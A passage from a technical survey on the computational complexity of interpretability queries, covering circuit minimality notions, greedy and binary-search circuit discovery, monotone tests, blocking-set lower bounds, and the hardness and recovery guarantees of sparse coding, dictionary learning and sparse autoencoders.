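For rule lists, where the first rule whose conditions all hold decides the outcome, Ordyniak and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the smallest change to an input that alters the decision. The algorithm picks a rule with a different outcome and changes the input's features to satisfy it. If an earlier rule still applies, one of that rule's conditions must be broken, so the algorithm tries each in turn. If each rule has at most *a* conditions and at most *k* changes are allowed, this takes about *aᵏ* sequences of choices for each target rule. With three conditions per rule and up to five changes, that is at most 243 sequences. The method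 is similar to the one for Vertex Cover, where each uncovered edge also has only a few possible repairs.

### Linear and additive models

Replacing the trees in an ensemble with linear models removes the benefit of having only a few. Consider three perceptrons that vote on inputs with three binary features:

- one outputs 1 if 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 8x₃ ≥ 11,
- one outputs 1 if 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 8x₃ ≤ 11,
- one always outputs 0.

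The majority is 1 only if the sum is exactly the target, 11. At the all-zeros input the output is 0, and the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when no choice of numbers adds up to the target. Finding even a subset-minimal reason for three perceptrons would therefore solve Subset Sum. Two linear models together can require an exact total, which neither can do alone, and merging them doesn't produce another linear model. As in the network of width two, the hardness depends on weights with many digits.

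The sorting method that finds a minimum-size sufficient reason for a single perceptron also works when the features' contributions to the sum aren't linear. An additive model outputs 1 if

g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ) + b ≥ 0,

where each gᵢ can be any function of one feature. If the output is 1, the only extra work is to find how far each gᵢ could fall if its feature took its worst value.

With 30 features that can each take 100 values, this requires 3,000 evaluations of the functions gᵢ, although there are 10⁶⁰ possible inputs. The same method works for a neural additive model, in which each gᵢ is a separate neural network. If a feature can take any value in an interval and gᵢ has one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, the graph of gᵢ consists of straight pieces with at most m bends. Its lowest point is at a bend or an end of the interval, so m + 2 evaluations are enough.

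The sorting method works for one input at a time. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient at every input is coNP-complete even for perceptrons, which are additive models. Additive models are also limited in what they can express, since the effect of one feature on the sum can't depend on another feature.

### Redundancy, sparse connections and modules

For circuits, Adolfi and colleagues tested parameters such as the number of layers and neurons and the size of weights and biases, but none that describe the pattern of connections. They suggest that experiments could show which other quantities stay small in real networks. Barceló and colleagues also ask for parameters that better reflect how hard models are to interpret in practice.

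Adolfi and colleagues mention redundancy as a structure that might make circuits easier to find. If one in a million circuits of the allowed size is sufficient, a program that draws circuits of that size at random will find a sufficient one after about a million draws on average. A theorem based on this would be useful only if researchers could show that trained networks have that many sufficient circuits.

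Sparse connections alone don't make the problem tractable. In the simpler Vertex Cover network from the previous section, each hidden neuron has one outgoing connection for each edge of its vertex, and each output neuron has two incoming connections. We can replace the input neuron's connections with biases on the hidden neurons. Since Vertex Cover is NP-hard even when every vertex has only a few edges, finding a smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard even when every neuron has only a few connections.

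The query does become FPT when connections are sparse and the circuit is small. A hidden neuron affects the output only if a path inside the circuit leads from it to an output neuron, so a smallest circuit contains only hidden neurons with such a path. If the network has one output neuron, an algorithm can therefore start at that neuron and work backwards, adding only neurons that feed into one it has already chosen. If each neuron has at most d incoming connections, the algorithm has to try at most about (2.72·d)ᵘ sets of u neurons, regardless of the size of the network. With four incoming connections per neuron, there are at most 226 million ways to choose ten hidden neurons, instead of 10³⁹.

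This doesn't contradict the hardness result for small circuits, because the output neuron in the Clique construction has an incoming connection from every edge neuron. Neurons in ordinary language models also have hundreds or thousands of incoming connections, though researchers have trained transformers in which most weights are zero. The argument does not extend to ablation, because the neurons one must delete together need not be connected to each other.

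Modularity could help even when the circuit is large. Suppose a network outputs 1 and consists of separate modules, each of which adds one number to the final sum. For each module, an algorithm tries every subset of neurons and records the largest possible contribution for each number of neurons. It then combines the modules one by one, again keeping only the largest total for each number of neurons. A network with 100 modules of 20 neurons has 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible circuits, but this method needs about 105 million runs of single modules. The sorting method for one hidden layer is the special case in which every module is a single neuron.

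Modules in a trained network would probably exchange information before the final sum. The algorithm would then also have to track every combination of values they could exchange, as in the network of width two. To be useful for real networks, a theorem about modularity would have to cover modules that exchange only a few numbers, each with limited precision.

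## Weaker forms of minimality that can be computed

Besides restricting the network, one can make the search easier by accepting a circuit that is not the smallest. A weaker guarantee may still be useful. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four notions of minimality, and each requires the circuit to pass some test of faithfulness, such as a run on one input or a call to a neural network verifier. From weakest to strongest, they are:

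- *Quasi-minimal:* removing some known component makes the circuit fail the test.
- *Locally minimal:* removing any single component makes it fail.
- *Subset-minimal:* removing any non-empty part makes it fail.
- *Minimum-size:* no circuit with fewer components passes.

### A network where the four notions differ

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the notions with a network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

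v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0.

The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. v₂ and v₃ cancel, and so do v₄ and v₅, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit passes the test if the XOR of its components equals x₂ on all four inputs.

| Notion | Example | Why it satisfies no stronger notion | Circuits that satisfy it, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | All six | v₆ can go | 16 |
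| Locally minimal | v₁, v₂, v₃ | v₂ and v₃ can go together | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | v₂, v₄ | v₁ alone is smaller | 5 |
| Minimum-size | v₁ | – | 1 |

The paper's example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal contains v₁ to v₅. But removing any one of these five changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal.

### Binary search for a breaking point

Adolfi and colleagues introduced quasi-minimal circuits because a fast algorithm can find them. The algorithm puts the hidden neurons in some order and considers the chain of circuits left after deleting the first neuron, the first two, and so on. The full network passes the test, so if the circuit with no hidden neurons fails, some circuit in the chain must pass while the next one fails.

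The algorithm finds such a place by binary search. It tests the circuit halfway along the chain, then searches the smaller circuits if that one passes and the larger ones if it fails. Each test halves the number of circuits left to search, so 16 tests are enough for the 36,864 MLP neurons of the smallest GPT-2 model. The algorithm returns the last circuit that passed and its breaking point, a neuron whose removal makes the circuit fail.

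Adolfi and colleagues assume that deleting every neuron always changes the output. This can be false if only hidden neurons can be deleted, because a network that outputs 0 may still output 0 without them. This case requires one extra test of whether the output stays the same with no hidden neurons. If it does, the circuit with no hidden neurons is the minimum-size circuit.

The result depends on the order of deletion. Suppose the algorithm deletes the components of the XOR network from v₆ down to v₁. The circuits left after 0, 1, 3 and 5 deletions pass, and those left after 2, 4 and 6 fail. The algorithm first tests the circuit left after three deletions, which passes, and then the one left after four, which fails. It returns v₁, v₂ and v₃, with v₃ as the breaking point, and never tests v₁ alone, which would also pass. In the opposite order, both of its tests fail and it returns the whole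 network.

A quasi-minimal circuit can therefore contain any number of unnecessary neurons. If one neuron produces the whole output and the other 36,863 do nothing, the algorithm returns all 36,864 when the important neuron comes first in the order, and only that neuron when it comes last. Adolfi and colleagues suggest choosing the order with a heuristic, such as one based on gradients, to favor small circuits. However, finding a quasi-minimal circuit within a size budget is NP-hard, because in the network built from a graph to encode Clique, every neuron of a sufficient circuit within the budget is a breaking point.

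Deleting the breaking point always breaks the circuit, but it may not affect the full network. In the earlier network with two redundant neurons, D and E, if the search deletes D first, it returns a circuit with E as its breaking point. Deleting E from the full network changes nothing, because D is still there.

### Quasi-minimal patching

The same idea works for patching, where the aim is to make the network give its output for one input, y, on every input in a set X. The query is to find a set of neurons that achieves this when they take their activations from y, and one neuron in the set that, if left unpatched while the others stay patched, makes the patching fail for at least one input in X. Adolfi and colleagues show that this can also be done in polynomial time.

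Here the chain runs from patching every hidden neuron to patching none. Patching all of them always works, because the output neurons then receive what they would receive for y. Patching none fails if some input in X normally gets a different output from y. With 1,000 pictures of dogs as X and a picture of a cat as y, the search takes about 16,000 runs for 36,864 neurons. It returns a set of neurons that, when patched, make the network classify every dog as a cat. It also identifies one neuron in the set which, if left unpatched while the others are patched, causes at least one dog not to be classified as a cat. As before, most of the patched neurons may be unnecessary.

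### Deleting components one at a time

Greedy deletion, the search used in the earlier certification experiments, is more thorough. It considers each component in turn and deletes it if the rest still passes. It can stop after one round or repeat until a round deletes nothing.

| Method | Tests for n components | Tests for n = 36,864 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About log₂ n | 16 | Quasi-minimal |
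| One pass | n | 36,864 | Encounters a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Repeated passes | Up to n(n + 1)/2 | Up to 680 million | Locally minimal |

The number of tests matters most when each test is slow. In the certification experiments, one pass over the 72 filters of the CIFAR-10 network took about 50 minutes on average, or 41 seconds per filter. Binary search would need at most seven tests, or about five minutes at the same rate.

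The guarantee for one pass is weak because a later deletion can make a component that was kept earlier unnecessary. In the redundant network, D and E each add 1 to the final sum, F subtracts 1, and the output is 1 when the sum is above zero. A pass in the order D, E, F keeps D, because deleting it would lower the sum from 1 to 0. It keeps E for the same reason and then deletes F. The resulting circuit of D and E is not even quasi-minimal, because either one could now be deleted. The pass did encounter a quasi-minimal circuit, the full network, when it tested D. A second pass would delete D and leave only E.

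Even repeated passes can stop at a poor circuit. In the XOR network, they delete v₆ and then get stuck at five components in any order, although v₁ alone is enough. Hadad and colleagues show that the gap can be much larger. Their network outputs

x + (p₁ − q₁) + (p₂ − q₂) + … + (pₘ − qₘ),

where every pᵢ and qᵢ equals max(0, x) and x lies between 0 and 1. The pairs cancel, so the component that supplies x is enough. But deleting only one member of a pair changes the output to 0 or 2x. With 1,000 pairs, greedy deletion keeps all 2,001 components.

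### When adding components never breaks a circuit

In all these failures, a small circuit passes but a larger one that contains it fails. In the XOR network, for example, v₁ passes but v₁ and v₂ together fail. A test is monotone if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.

Hadad and colleagues prove that with a monotone test, a single pass of greedy deletion gives a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the algorithm ends with a circuit C, but some smaller circuit C′ inside C also passes the test. Choose a component c that is in C but not in C′. When the algorithm tried deleting c, the current circuit still contained all of C, so the circuit left without c contained all of C′. By monotonicity, that circuit would have passed the test, and the algorithm would have deleted c. This contradicts c being in C.

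If the test is monotone, binary search can also find a subset-minimal circuit. The breaking point it finds remains necessary however many other neurons one deletes later, so an algorithm can keep that neuron, discard the neurons before it in the order, and search the rest for another breaking point. It stops when the neurons it has kept pass the test by themselves, and those neurons are the circuit. If the circuit has 10 neurons, finding it among 36,864 takes at most about 170 tests.

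Finding a minimum-size circuit remains NP-hard even when the test is monotone, meaning that adding neurons to a sufficient circuit never makes it insufficient. The network that encodes Clique has this property because it has no negative connection weights and outputs 1.

Tests that set missing components to zero are often not monotone, because adding back a component with a negative effect, such as F, can break a circuit. A single pass with such a test therefore guarantees very little about minimality, even if a verifier certifies every step.

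Hadad and colleagues propose a different test. The circuit must be faithful for every input in a neighborhood Z, whichever input in a neighborhood Z′ supplies the activations of the missing components. They prove that this test is monotone under two conditions:

- Z′ contains Z.
- Any mixture of activations from different inputs in Z′ is also the activation pattern of a single input in Z′.

The idea behind the proof is that a component added to the circuit computes its own value instead of receiving a patch. Under these conditions, it could have received the same value as a patch, so the test of the smaller circuit already covers this case. The larger circuit's worst error therefore can't exceed the smaller circuit's.

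The condition on mixtures is very restrictive if the network has more than one hidden layer, because the activations of the first hidden layer determine those of the second. If every mixture could occur, the same first-layer activations would have to occur with every value that a second-layer neuron takes in Z′. This is possible only if that neuron has the same value throughout Z′.

A stricter test is monotone for every network. It calculates a range for each component, layer by layer, that contains every value the component can compute while its inputs stay within their own ranges. A circuit passes if it is faithful whatever values the missing components take within their ranges. A component added to a passing circuit computes a value within its range, so the test of the smaller circuit has already covered that value. But the ranges allow combinations of values that never occur together,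 so the test may reject small circuits that work well.

### Subset-minimal circuits without monotonicity

In 2025, Adolfi and colleagues said the complexity of finding a subset-minimal sufficient circuit of any size was an open problem, both for one input and for every input. Such a circuit always exists, because one can start from the full network and keep removing parts as long as the rest is sufficient, but it is difficult to know which parts to remove together.

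The search is NP-hard for networks with at least two output neurons. The reduction from Subset Sum in the previous section shows this if we put all its numbers in a single hidden layer. Four hidden neurons then add 3, 5, 8 and −5 to a sum, and the two outputs together require the sum to be exactly 11.

As before, a sufficient circuit is either the full network or a choice of numbers that add up to 11. The full network is therefore subset-minimal exactly when no such choice exists, so an algorithm that always returned a subset-minimal circuit would solve Subset Sum. (If the hidden neurons get their values from biases, the input has no effect, so the search is hard for every input too.)

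The problem remains hard even when the weights are small, which we can show by reducing from Exact Cover instead. In Exact Cover, we must choose groups so that each element belongs to exactly one chosen group. Each group gets a hidden neuron that adds 1 for each of its elements, and two output neurons per element check that the element's total is exactly 1. One extra hidden neuron subtracts the surplus so that the full network passes these checks. The weights can stay small because Exact Cover is NP-hard even when every element is in at most three groups.

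Repeated passes of greedy deletion find locally minimal circuits but can get stuck before reaching subset-minimal ones. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds subset-minimal circuits for all such networks. Both reductions rely on a neuron with a negative effect, which makes the test non-monotone.

### Blocking sets and the smallest circuit

With a monotone test, one can sometimes find a minimum-size circuit, or at least prove a lower bound on circuit size. Hadad and colleagues do this with blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal makes every circuit fail. To check whether a set is blocking under a monotone test, it is enough to remove it from the full network and see whether the rest fails, because if it does, so does every smaller circuit without those components. The ablation query and the necessary-circuit query, which differ in general, therefore have the same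 solutions for monotone tests.

A circuit passes a monotone test exactly when it contains at least one component from every blocking set. If it contains no component from some blocking set, it fails by definition. Conversely, if a circuit fails, the components outside it form a blocking set, and the circuit contains none of them. Finding a minimum-size circuit is therefore a Hitting Set problem in which the sets to hit are the blocking sets.

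For example, in the small network from the first section, the hidden neurons A, B and C add 3, 2 and 2 to a sum that must exceed 2. Deleting any one of them leaves the output unchanged. Deleting A and B changes it, and so does deleting A and C, but deleting B and C does not. The smallest set that contains a member of both {A, B} and {A, C} is {A}, which is the minimum-size circuit.

The algorithm that Hadad and colleagues built on this duality has three steps:

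1. Delete every set of t components from the full network in turn, starting with t = 1, and record the sets that break it. Skip any set that contains a blocking set already found.
2. Use a solver to find a smallest set that hits all the recorded blocking sets.
3. Test this set as a circuit. If it passes, return it. Otherwise, increase t by one and repeat.

Every faithful circuit must include at least one element of each recorded blocking set, so none can be smaller than the solver's answer. If that answer passes the test, it is a minimum-size circuit. If it fails, its size is still a lower bound, so any circuit of that size found by greedy deletion is minimum-size. If greedy deletion finds a larger circuit, a minimum-size circuit is smaller by at most the difference.

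Without monotonicity, the algorithm can return a wrong answer. In the XOR network, deleting any one of v₁ to v₅ changes the output. The algorithm would record five blocking sets with one component each, and so return all five components as a minimum-size circuit, although v₁ alone is enough.

Hitting Set is NP-hard, but solvers often handle it well in practice. Finding the blocking sets can take longer, since a network with 36,864 neurons has about 8 trillion sets of three. Redundancy makes this search harder, because breaking a behavior with many backups requires deleting many neurons at once. The Clique construction for a graph with 20 vertices, an edge between every pair and k = 10 has 210 hidden neurons, and its smallest blocking sets contain 11 of them. A search that stopped at sets of three would find no blocking sets and give a lower bound of zero, and there are about 7 × 10¹⁷ sets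 of 11 to consider.

Hadad and colleagues compared the algorithm with binary search and one pass of greedy deletion on their network for handwritten digits. They give its size as both 31 and 34 neurons, but its layers add up to 34. They ran each method on 50 images, one at a time. The verifier had to certify each circuit for all inputs within 0.01 of the image, while neurons outside the circuit could take their activations from any input within 0.012. The search for blocking sets was limited to sets of at most three neurons. A network with 34 neurons has 6,579 such sets, so the search could require up to 6,579 calls to the verifier per image, each with a limit of 30 seconds. Unlike the steps of greedy deletion, these calls don't depend on each other's results, so 14 ran in parallel.

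Binary search finished first but returned the largest circuits. Greedy deletion took longer and found smaller ones, and the hitting-set method was the slowest. No circuit was smaller than the lower bound for its image. In some runs greedy deletion reached the bound exactly, and in some the verifier certified the hitting set itself as a faithful circuit. (In one case the empty circuit passed, and Hadad and colleagues left it out of the results.)

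These results suggest that greedy deletion can find minimum-size circuits in small networks, but they don't prove that it did so in these runs. The lower bound requires a monotone test. Because the digit network has two hidden layers, the theorem about mixtures covers it only if no neuron in the second layer varies within the patching neighborhood, which is unlikely. The bound could also be too high if a call that timed out counted as a failure, because the algorithm would then record a set as blocking when it might not be.

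## Sparse coding, dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

Even a minimum-size circuit explains little if nobody can tell what its neurons do. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they activate in several unrelated contexts, so researchers often look for circuits among learned features. A feature is a direction in activation space that ideally corresponds to something people can recognize, such as percent signs or adverbs of frequency. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, but they interfere little as long as only a few features are active at once.

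The usual tool for finding such features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of another network. For an activation vector x, it computes

z = σ(Wx + b), and x̂ = Dz + b′.

The encoder produces the code z, which has one number per feature, most of them zero. The decoder uses z to compute x̂, a reconstruction of x. D is the dictionary, and its columns are the feature directions, called atoms. The function σ can be ReLU, with a training penalty on the sum of the code's values, or TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts all the weights to bring x̂ close to x.

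In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16,896 atoms on 768-dimensional activations from the smallest GPT-2 model. On average, about 36 features were active at a time, and the normalized reconstruction error was 6.1%.

A researcher can then write each activation as a sum of features plus an error term, and delete features instead of neurons. This doesn't make the circuit queries easier in general, because the features in a dictionary may be the neurons themselves. Using features also adds the problem of finding them.

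### Choosing the atoms for one activation

Sparse coding is the problem of writing a vector as a combination of a few atoms from a known dictionary:

minimize ‖x − Dz‖² over all z with ‖z‖₀ ≤ k,

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries in z. Once the atoms are chosen, ordinary least squares gives the best coefficients quickly. The hard part is choosing them, since there are about 4 × 10¹¹⁰ ways to pick 36 atoms from 16,896.

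Natarajan (1995), in *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*, proved that minimizing the number of atoms for a fixed permitted error is NP-hard. His reduction starts from the version of Exact Cover where every group has three elements. Each element becomes a coordinate, and each group becomes an atom with 1s at its three elements and 0s elsewhere. The target x has a 1 in every coordinate.

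With m elements, m/3 atoms have m non-zero entries in total, so they can cover every coordinate only if they don't overlap. Each coordinate they miss adds 1 to the error. So m/3 atoms can bring the error below 1 exactly when an exact cover exists. For six elements and the groups {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}, the atoms for {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} add up to the target. Without {4,5,6}, the error is at least 1 because the other two atoms miss coordinate 6.

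The coefficients in this solution are all 0 or 1, so the problem stays NP-hard when coefficients can't be negative (Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues, 2019, *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*). Most sparse autoencoders have this constraint.

Foster, Karloff and Thaler (2014), in *Variable Selection is Hard*, showed that the problem is hard even to approximate, when the algorithm may both use too many atoms and leave some error. Their simplest proof uses a known reduction from SAT to Set Cover, the problem of choosing the fewest groups that together contain every element. If the SAT formula is satisfiable, some k of the p groups cover every element without overlapping. Otherwise, any choice of about k·ln p groups leaves an element uncovered. For 16,896 groups, ln p is about 9.7.

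One uncovered element adds a squared error of only 1, so Foster and colleagues repeat every coordinate r times, which raises the error to at least r. An algorithm that used fewer than k·ln p atoms and kept the error below r would decide whether the formula is satisfiable. Under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, their main theorem rules out even a factor that grows faster than any power of log p.

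The theorem covers errors whose share of the target's squared length shrinks to zero as the number of coordinates grows. Users of autoencoders accept a fixed share, such as a few percent, which makes the satisfiable instances in this proof much easier. The k right atoms in these instances don't overlap, so a greedy algorithm that uses 10k atoms, ten times as many as necessary, leaves at most 10% of the squared length unexplained. Using that many extra atoms would defeat much of the purpose of a sparse code.

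### Choosing the dictionary

Dictionary learning means finding the atoms as well as the codes. For activations x₁, …, xₚ and a fixed number of atoms, the objective is to

minimize ‖x₁ − Dz₁‖² + … + ‖xₚ − Dzₚ‖² over D and all codes with ‖zⱼ‖₀ ≤ k.

An exact version requires every Dzⱼ to equal xⱼ and minimizes the total number of non-zero entries in the codes. For example, the codes for the activations (3,3), (2,−2) and (5,5) have six non-zero entries in total with the atoms (1,0) and (0,1), but only three with the atoms (1,1) and (1,−1).

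Tillmann (2014) proves in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* that exact dictionary learning is NP-hard, even when there are as many atoms as dimensions. Practical algorithms often solve a sparse coding problem at every step, but he notes that this alone doesn't prove dictionary learning hard, because another method might avoid those steps.

Sparse coding is easy in that case. The atoms form a basis, so each activation has exactly one code, which can be found by solving a set of linear equations. If Y is the matrix of activations, the codes are D⁻¹Y. Learning the dictionary then means finding an invertible matrix whose product with Y is as sparse as possible, a problem already known to be NP-hard. All of the hardness therefore comes from choosing the atoms. Tillmann also shows that the smallest number of non-zero entries is hard to approximate,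 again under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

The problem is trivial if there are at least as many atoms as activations, because each activation can be its own atom. Researchers train sparse autoencoders on billions of activations, far more than the number of atoms.

Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015), in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, gave another NP-hardness proof, by reduction from a graph-cutting problem. They also gave an algorithm proven to converge to stationary points, where no small change gives a first-order improvement. These points can still be much worse than the best dictionary.

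### When greedy selection works

Orthogonal matching pursuit is a standard greedy algorithm for sparse coding. It keeps a residual, which starts as x. At each step, it picks the atom with the largest inner product (in absolute value) with the residual, recomputes the coefficients of all the chosen atoms by least squares, and subtracts the resulting approximation from x to get the new residual.

Orthogonal matching pursuit can pick a wrong atom at the first step. Let x = (1,1,0), and let the atoms be e₁ = (1,0,0), e₂ = (0,1,0) and a = (2,2,1)/3, all of length 1. Two atoms are enough, because x = e₁ + e₂. But their inner products with x are both 1, while that of a is 4/3, so the algorithm picks a. The residual is (1,1,−4)/9, and the next choice is e₁ or e₂. Either one, combined with a, leaves a squared error of 0.2, so the algorithm has to select all three atoms. The recomputed coefficient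 of a is then zero. Plain matching pursuit, which doesn't recompute earlier coefficients, never reaches zero error in this example.

The algorithm fails because a is too similar to e₁ and e₂. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms of length 1. In the example it is 2/3. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, proved that orthogonal matching pursuit recovers every combination of k atoms if

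k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

The proof compares inner products. Suppose x combines k atoms and its largest coefficient is c. The inner product of x with the atom that has this coefficient is at least c − (k − 1)μc, because each of the other atoms can cancel at most μc. An atom outside the combination has an inner product with x of at most kμc. If 1 − (k − 1)μ is greater than kμ, which is the condition above, the algorithm picks one of the k atoms. The residual is again a combination of the same k atoms, so the argument applies to every later step, and the algorithm finishes after at most k steps. The same condition guarantees success for basis pursuit, which minimizes the sum of the absolute coefficients by linear programming. In the example, the bound is 1.25, so the guarantee applies only when k = 1.

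A dictionary with many more atoms than dimensions can't have very low coherence. For N atoms in d dimensions, the Welch bound says that

μ ≥ √((N − d)/(d(N − 1))).

For 12,288 atoms in 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.035. The bound on k is then at most 14.8, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active features. The limit is also 14 for the 16,896 atoms of O'Neill and colleagues, but their autoencoder had about 36 active features on average. The limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions, so wider activations raise it only slowly.

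These figures assume the best possible arrangement of atoms. Trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) note in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. Such pairs put μ close to 1, so the guarantee covers only one active feature.

The guarantee also requires x to be an exact combination of k atoms, which real activations are not. For inexact combinations, Tropp proved that the algorithm's error is at most √(1 + 6k) times the smallest possible error with k atoms, under a stricter condition on the overlaps. At μ = 0.035, that condition allows k up to 9, where the factor is 7.4. If the best nine atoms left 6% of the squared length of x unexplained, the error bound would exceed the length of x and so be vacuous.

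Greedy selection often works beyond these limits, because the bound is for the worst combination of atoms and coefficients. *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS* (2014) proves that a weaker condition is enough when the coefficients decay in size. For random dictionaries, compressed sensing theory shows that recovery succeeds with high probability if k·log(N/k) is below some constant fraction of d. With 36 active features among 16,896, k·ln(N/k) is about 220, compared with 768 dimensions. Trained dictionaries are not random, so this only suggests that recovery may be possible.

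### When a code is unique

A vector can have several equally sparse codes, and then no algorithm can determine which is right. For example, with the two-dimensional atoms (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (1,−1), the vector (3,1) equals both 3·(1,0) + (0,1) and 2·(1,1) + (1,−1). Both codes use two atoms with positive coefficients.

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. If two different codes that each use at most k atoms give the same vector, subtracting one from the other gives a dependency among at most 2k atoms. All codes with at most k atoms are therefore unique exactly when the spark is greater than 2k. In 768 dimensions, any 769 vectors are dependent, so this condition can hold for k up to 384. A code with between 15 and 384 atoms can be unique even though Tropp's coherence bound doesn't guarantee that a fast algorithm finds it. Computing the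 spark is NP-hard.

*Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses the same condition for networks trained to classify data that come from a few active hidden variables. Under further assumptions about the data and the network, it proves that the part of the representation visible to the classifier uniquely determines those variables if the spark exceeds 2k.

### Recovering an unknown dictionary

Dictionary learning can also become easy when the data have enough structure. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, studied dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions, the case that Tillmann later proved NP-hard. They assumed random, sparse codes. On the order of n log n activations then determine the codes of an n-atom dictionary, and a polynomial-time algorithm probably recovers both the dictionary and the codes if the codes are sparse enough. The two results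 are compatible because the hard instances come from a graph problem and their activations do not follow this random model.

*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. It assumes random codes and inner products of at most μ/√n between atoms, where n is the number of dimensions and μ here is a constant of the dictionary. The algorithm allows nearly as many active features as the best algorithms can handle when they already know the dictionary.

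Other methods require sparser codes. *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) allows the number of active features to grow with the fourth root of the number of dimensions for approximate recovery, and with the fifth root for exact recovery. For 768 dimensions, these roots are about 5 and 4, though the theorems also involve unspecified constants.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are a sparse autoencoder's unique best solution in the limit of extreme sparsity, if no two feature directions have a positive inner product. In that limit, almost every activation contains at most one feature. When more features are active, the recovered values can shrink or vanish. An autoencoder with 36 active features is far outside this limit.

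*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the data determine the smallest set of features that explains them, even if the number of features is unknown. The theorem assumes, among other things, that each activation contains only a limited number of features, that these are nearly perpendicular, and that there are at least as many activations as features.

Nelson and colleagues ask when two training runs must give nearly the same result, whether or not it corresponds to true features. They prove that learning the same dictionary isn't enough, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different atoms. A classical condition that prevents this, the restricted isometry property, requires the atoms in every small set to be nearly perpendicular to one another. Checking it directly means going through every set of the relevant size.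 Nelson and colleagues require it only for the sets of atoms used by pairs of observed codes, and 10,000 activations give about 50 million pairs.

They prove that the dictionary and codes are then nearly the same in every run, apart from order and sign, if the codes are also varied enough. This requires, for example, that no two atoms always occur together. The theorem assumes unlimited data. In experiments, their modified autoencoders were more stable than the standard TopK version and had lower reconstruction error.

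### What one encoder pass loses

A sparse coding algorithm searches for the best code separately for each activation. A sparse autoencoder replaces this search with a single pass through its encoder. Statisticians call this amortized inference, and the resulting loss in quality is called the amortization gap.

O'Neill and colleagues proved that the gap can't be zero for an encoder with one linear step followed by one nonlinear function, such as ReLU, when there are more features than dimensions and the encoder must handle every combination of at least two features. Suppose such an encoder always returned the correct code. When only feature 1 is active, its entry before the ReLU must equal its value, and feature 2's entry must be zero or less. The reverse holds when only feature 2 is active. When both are active, the linear step adds the two results, so each entry is still correct only if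 the other feature adds exactly zero to it.

Since this applies to every pair, no feature may affect another's entry. The matrix WD, which turns true codes into the encoder's entries, must therefore be diagonal with no zeros on the diagonal. Such a matrix with 16,896 rows has rank 16,896. But WD passes through an activation with 768 dimensions, so its rank is at most 768. The same argument works for TopK, because it leaves the values it keeps unchanged.

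The theorem requires exact values for every combination, but for many inputs an encoder can still find which atoms are active. If all k active features have the same value, scoring each atom once by its inner product with x ranks the active atoms first whenever k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. This is Tropp's condition again, and the calculation is the same as for the first greedy step.

When feature values are very unequal, a single pass can rank an inactive atom above an active one. Suppose one feature has value 10 and another has value 0.1, and their atoms are perpendicular. An inactive atom whose inner product with the first atom is 0.035 gets a score of about 0.35, while the second active atom gets only 0.1. Matching pursuit subtracts the first feature before choosing the next atom, so it correctly picks the second active atom.

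O'Neill and colleagues compared sparse coding with the autoencoder on artificial data that had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three of the features active. Sparse coding recovered the true codes better, and its correlation score was more than 10% higher when both the dictionary and the codes were unknown. They then compared three encoders on GPT-2. They measured interpretability by having one copy of a language model explain a feature and another use the explanation to predict where the feature activates.

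| Encoder | Normalized error | Active features | Unused features | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 6.1% | 35.7 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| With a hidden layer | 5.5% | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Search with 100 steps | 7.0% | 18.6 | None | About 0.6 |

The hidden layer reduced both the error and the number of active features. This is evidence against the worry that a more powerful encoder must produce less interpretable features, although O'Neill and colleagues say the large difference in scores still needs an explanation. The search, which they consider poorly tuned, used about half as many features (not counting values below 0.00001) and left a larger error, so its result is hard to compare with the others.

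*From Flat to Hierarchical* and *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, two papers from 2025, build a better search into the encoder by running matching pursuit for a fixed number of steps. Each step picks the atom that best matches the residual and subtracts its contribution, and training adjusts the dictionary to this procedure. The residual is then perpendicular to the latest atom, so the next atom must capture something that the latest one did not. This suits hierarchical concepts, where a specific feature adds detail to a general one. This encoder takes one round of inner products per active feature instead of one in total. The search is still greedy, so it would also pick the wrong atom first for (1,1,0) with the dictionary from the earlier example.

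### Why training runs find different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one matching in polynomial time, to pair the features of two autoencoders. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

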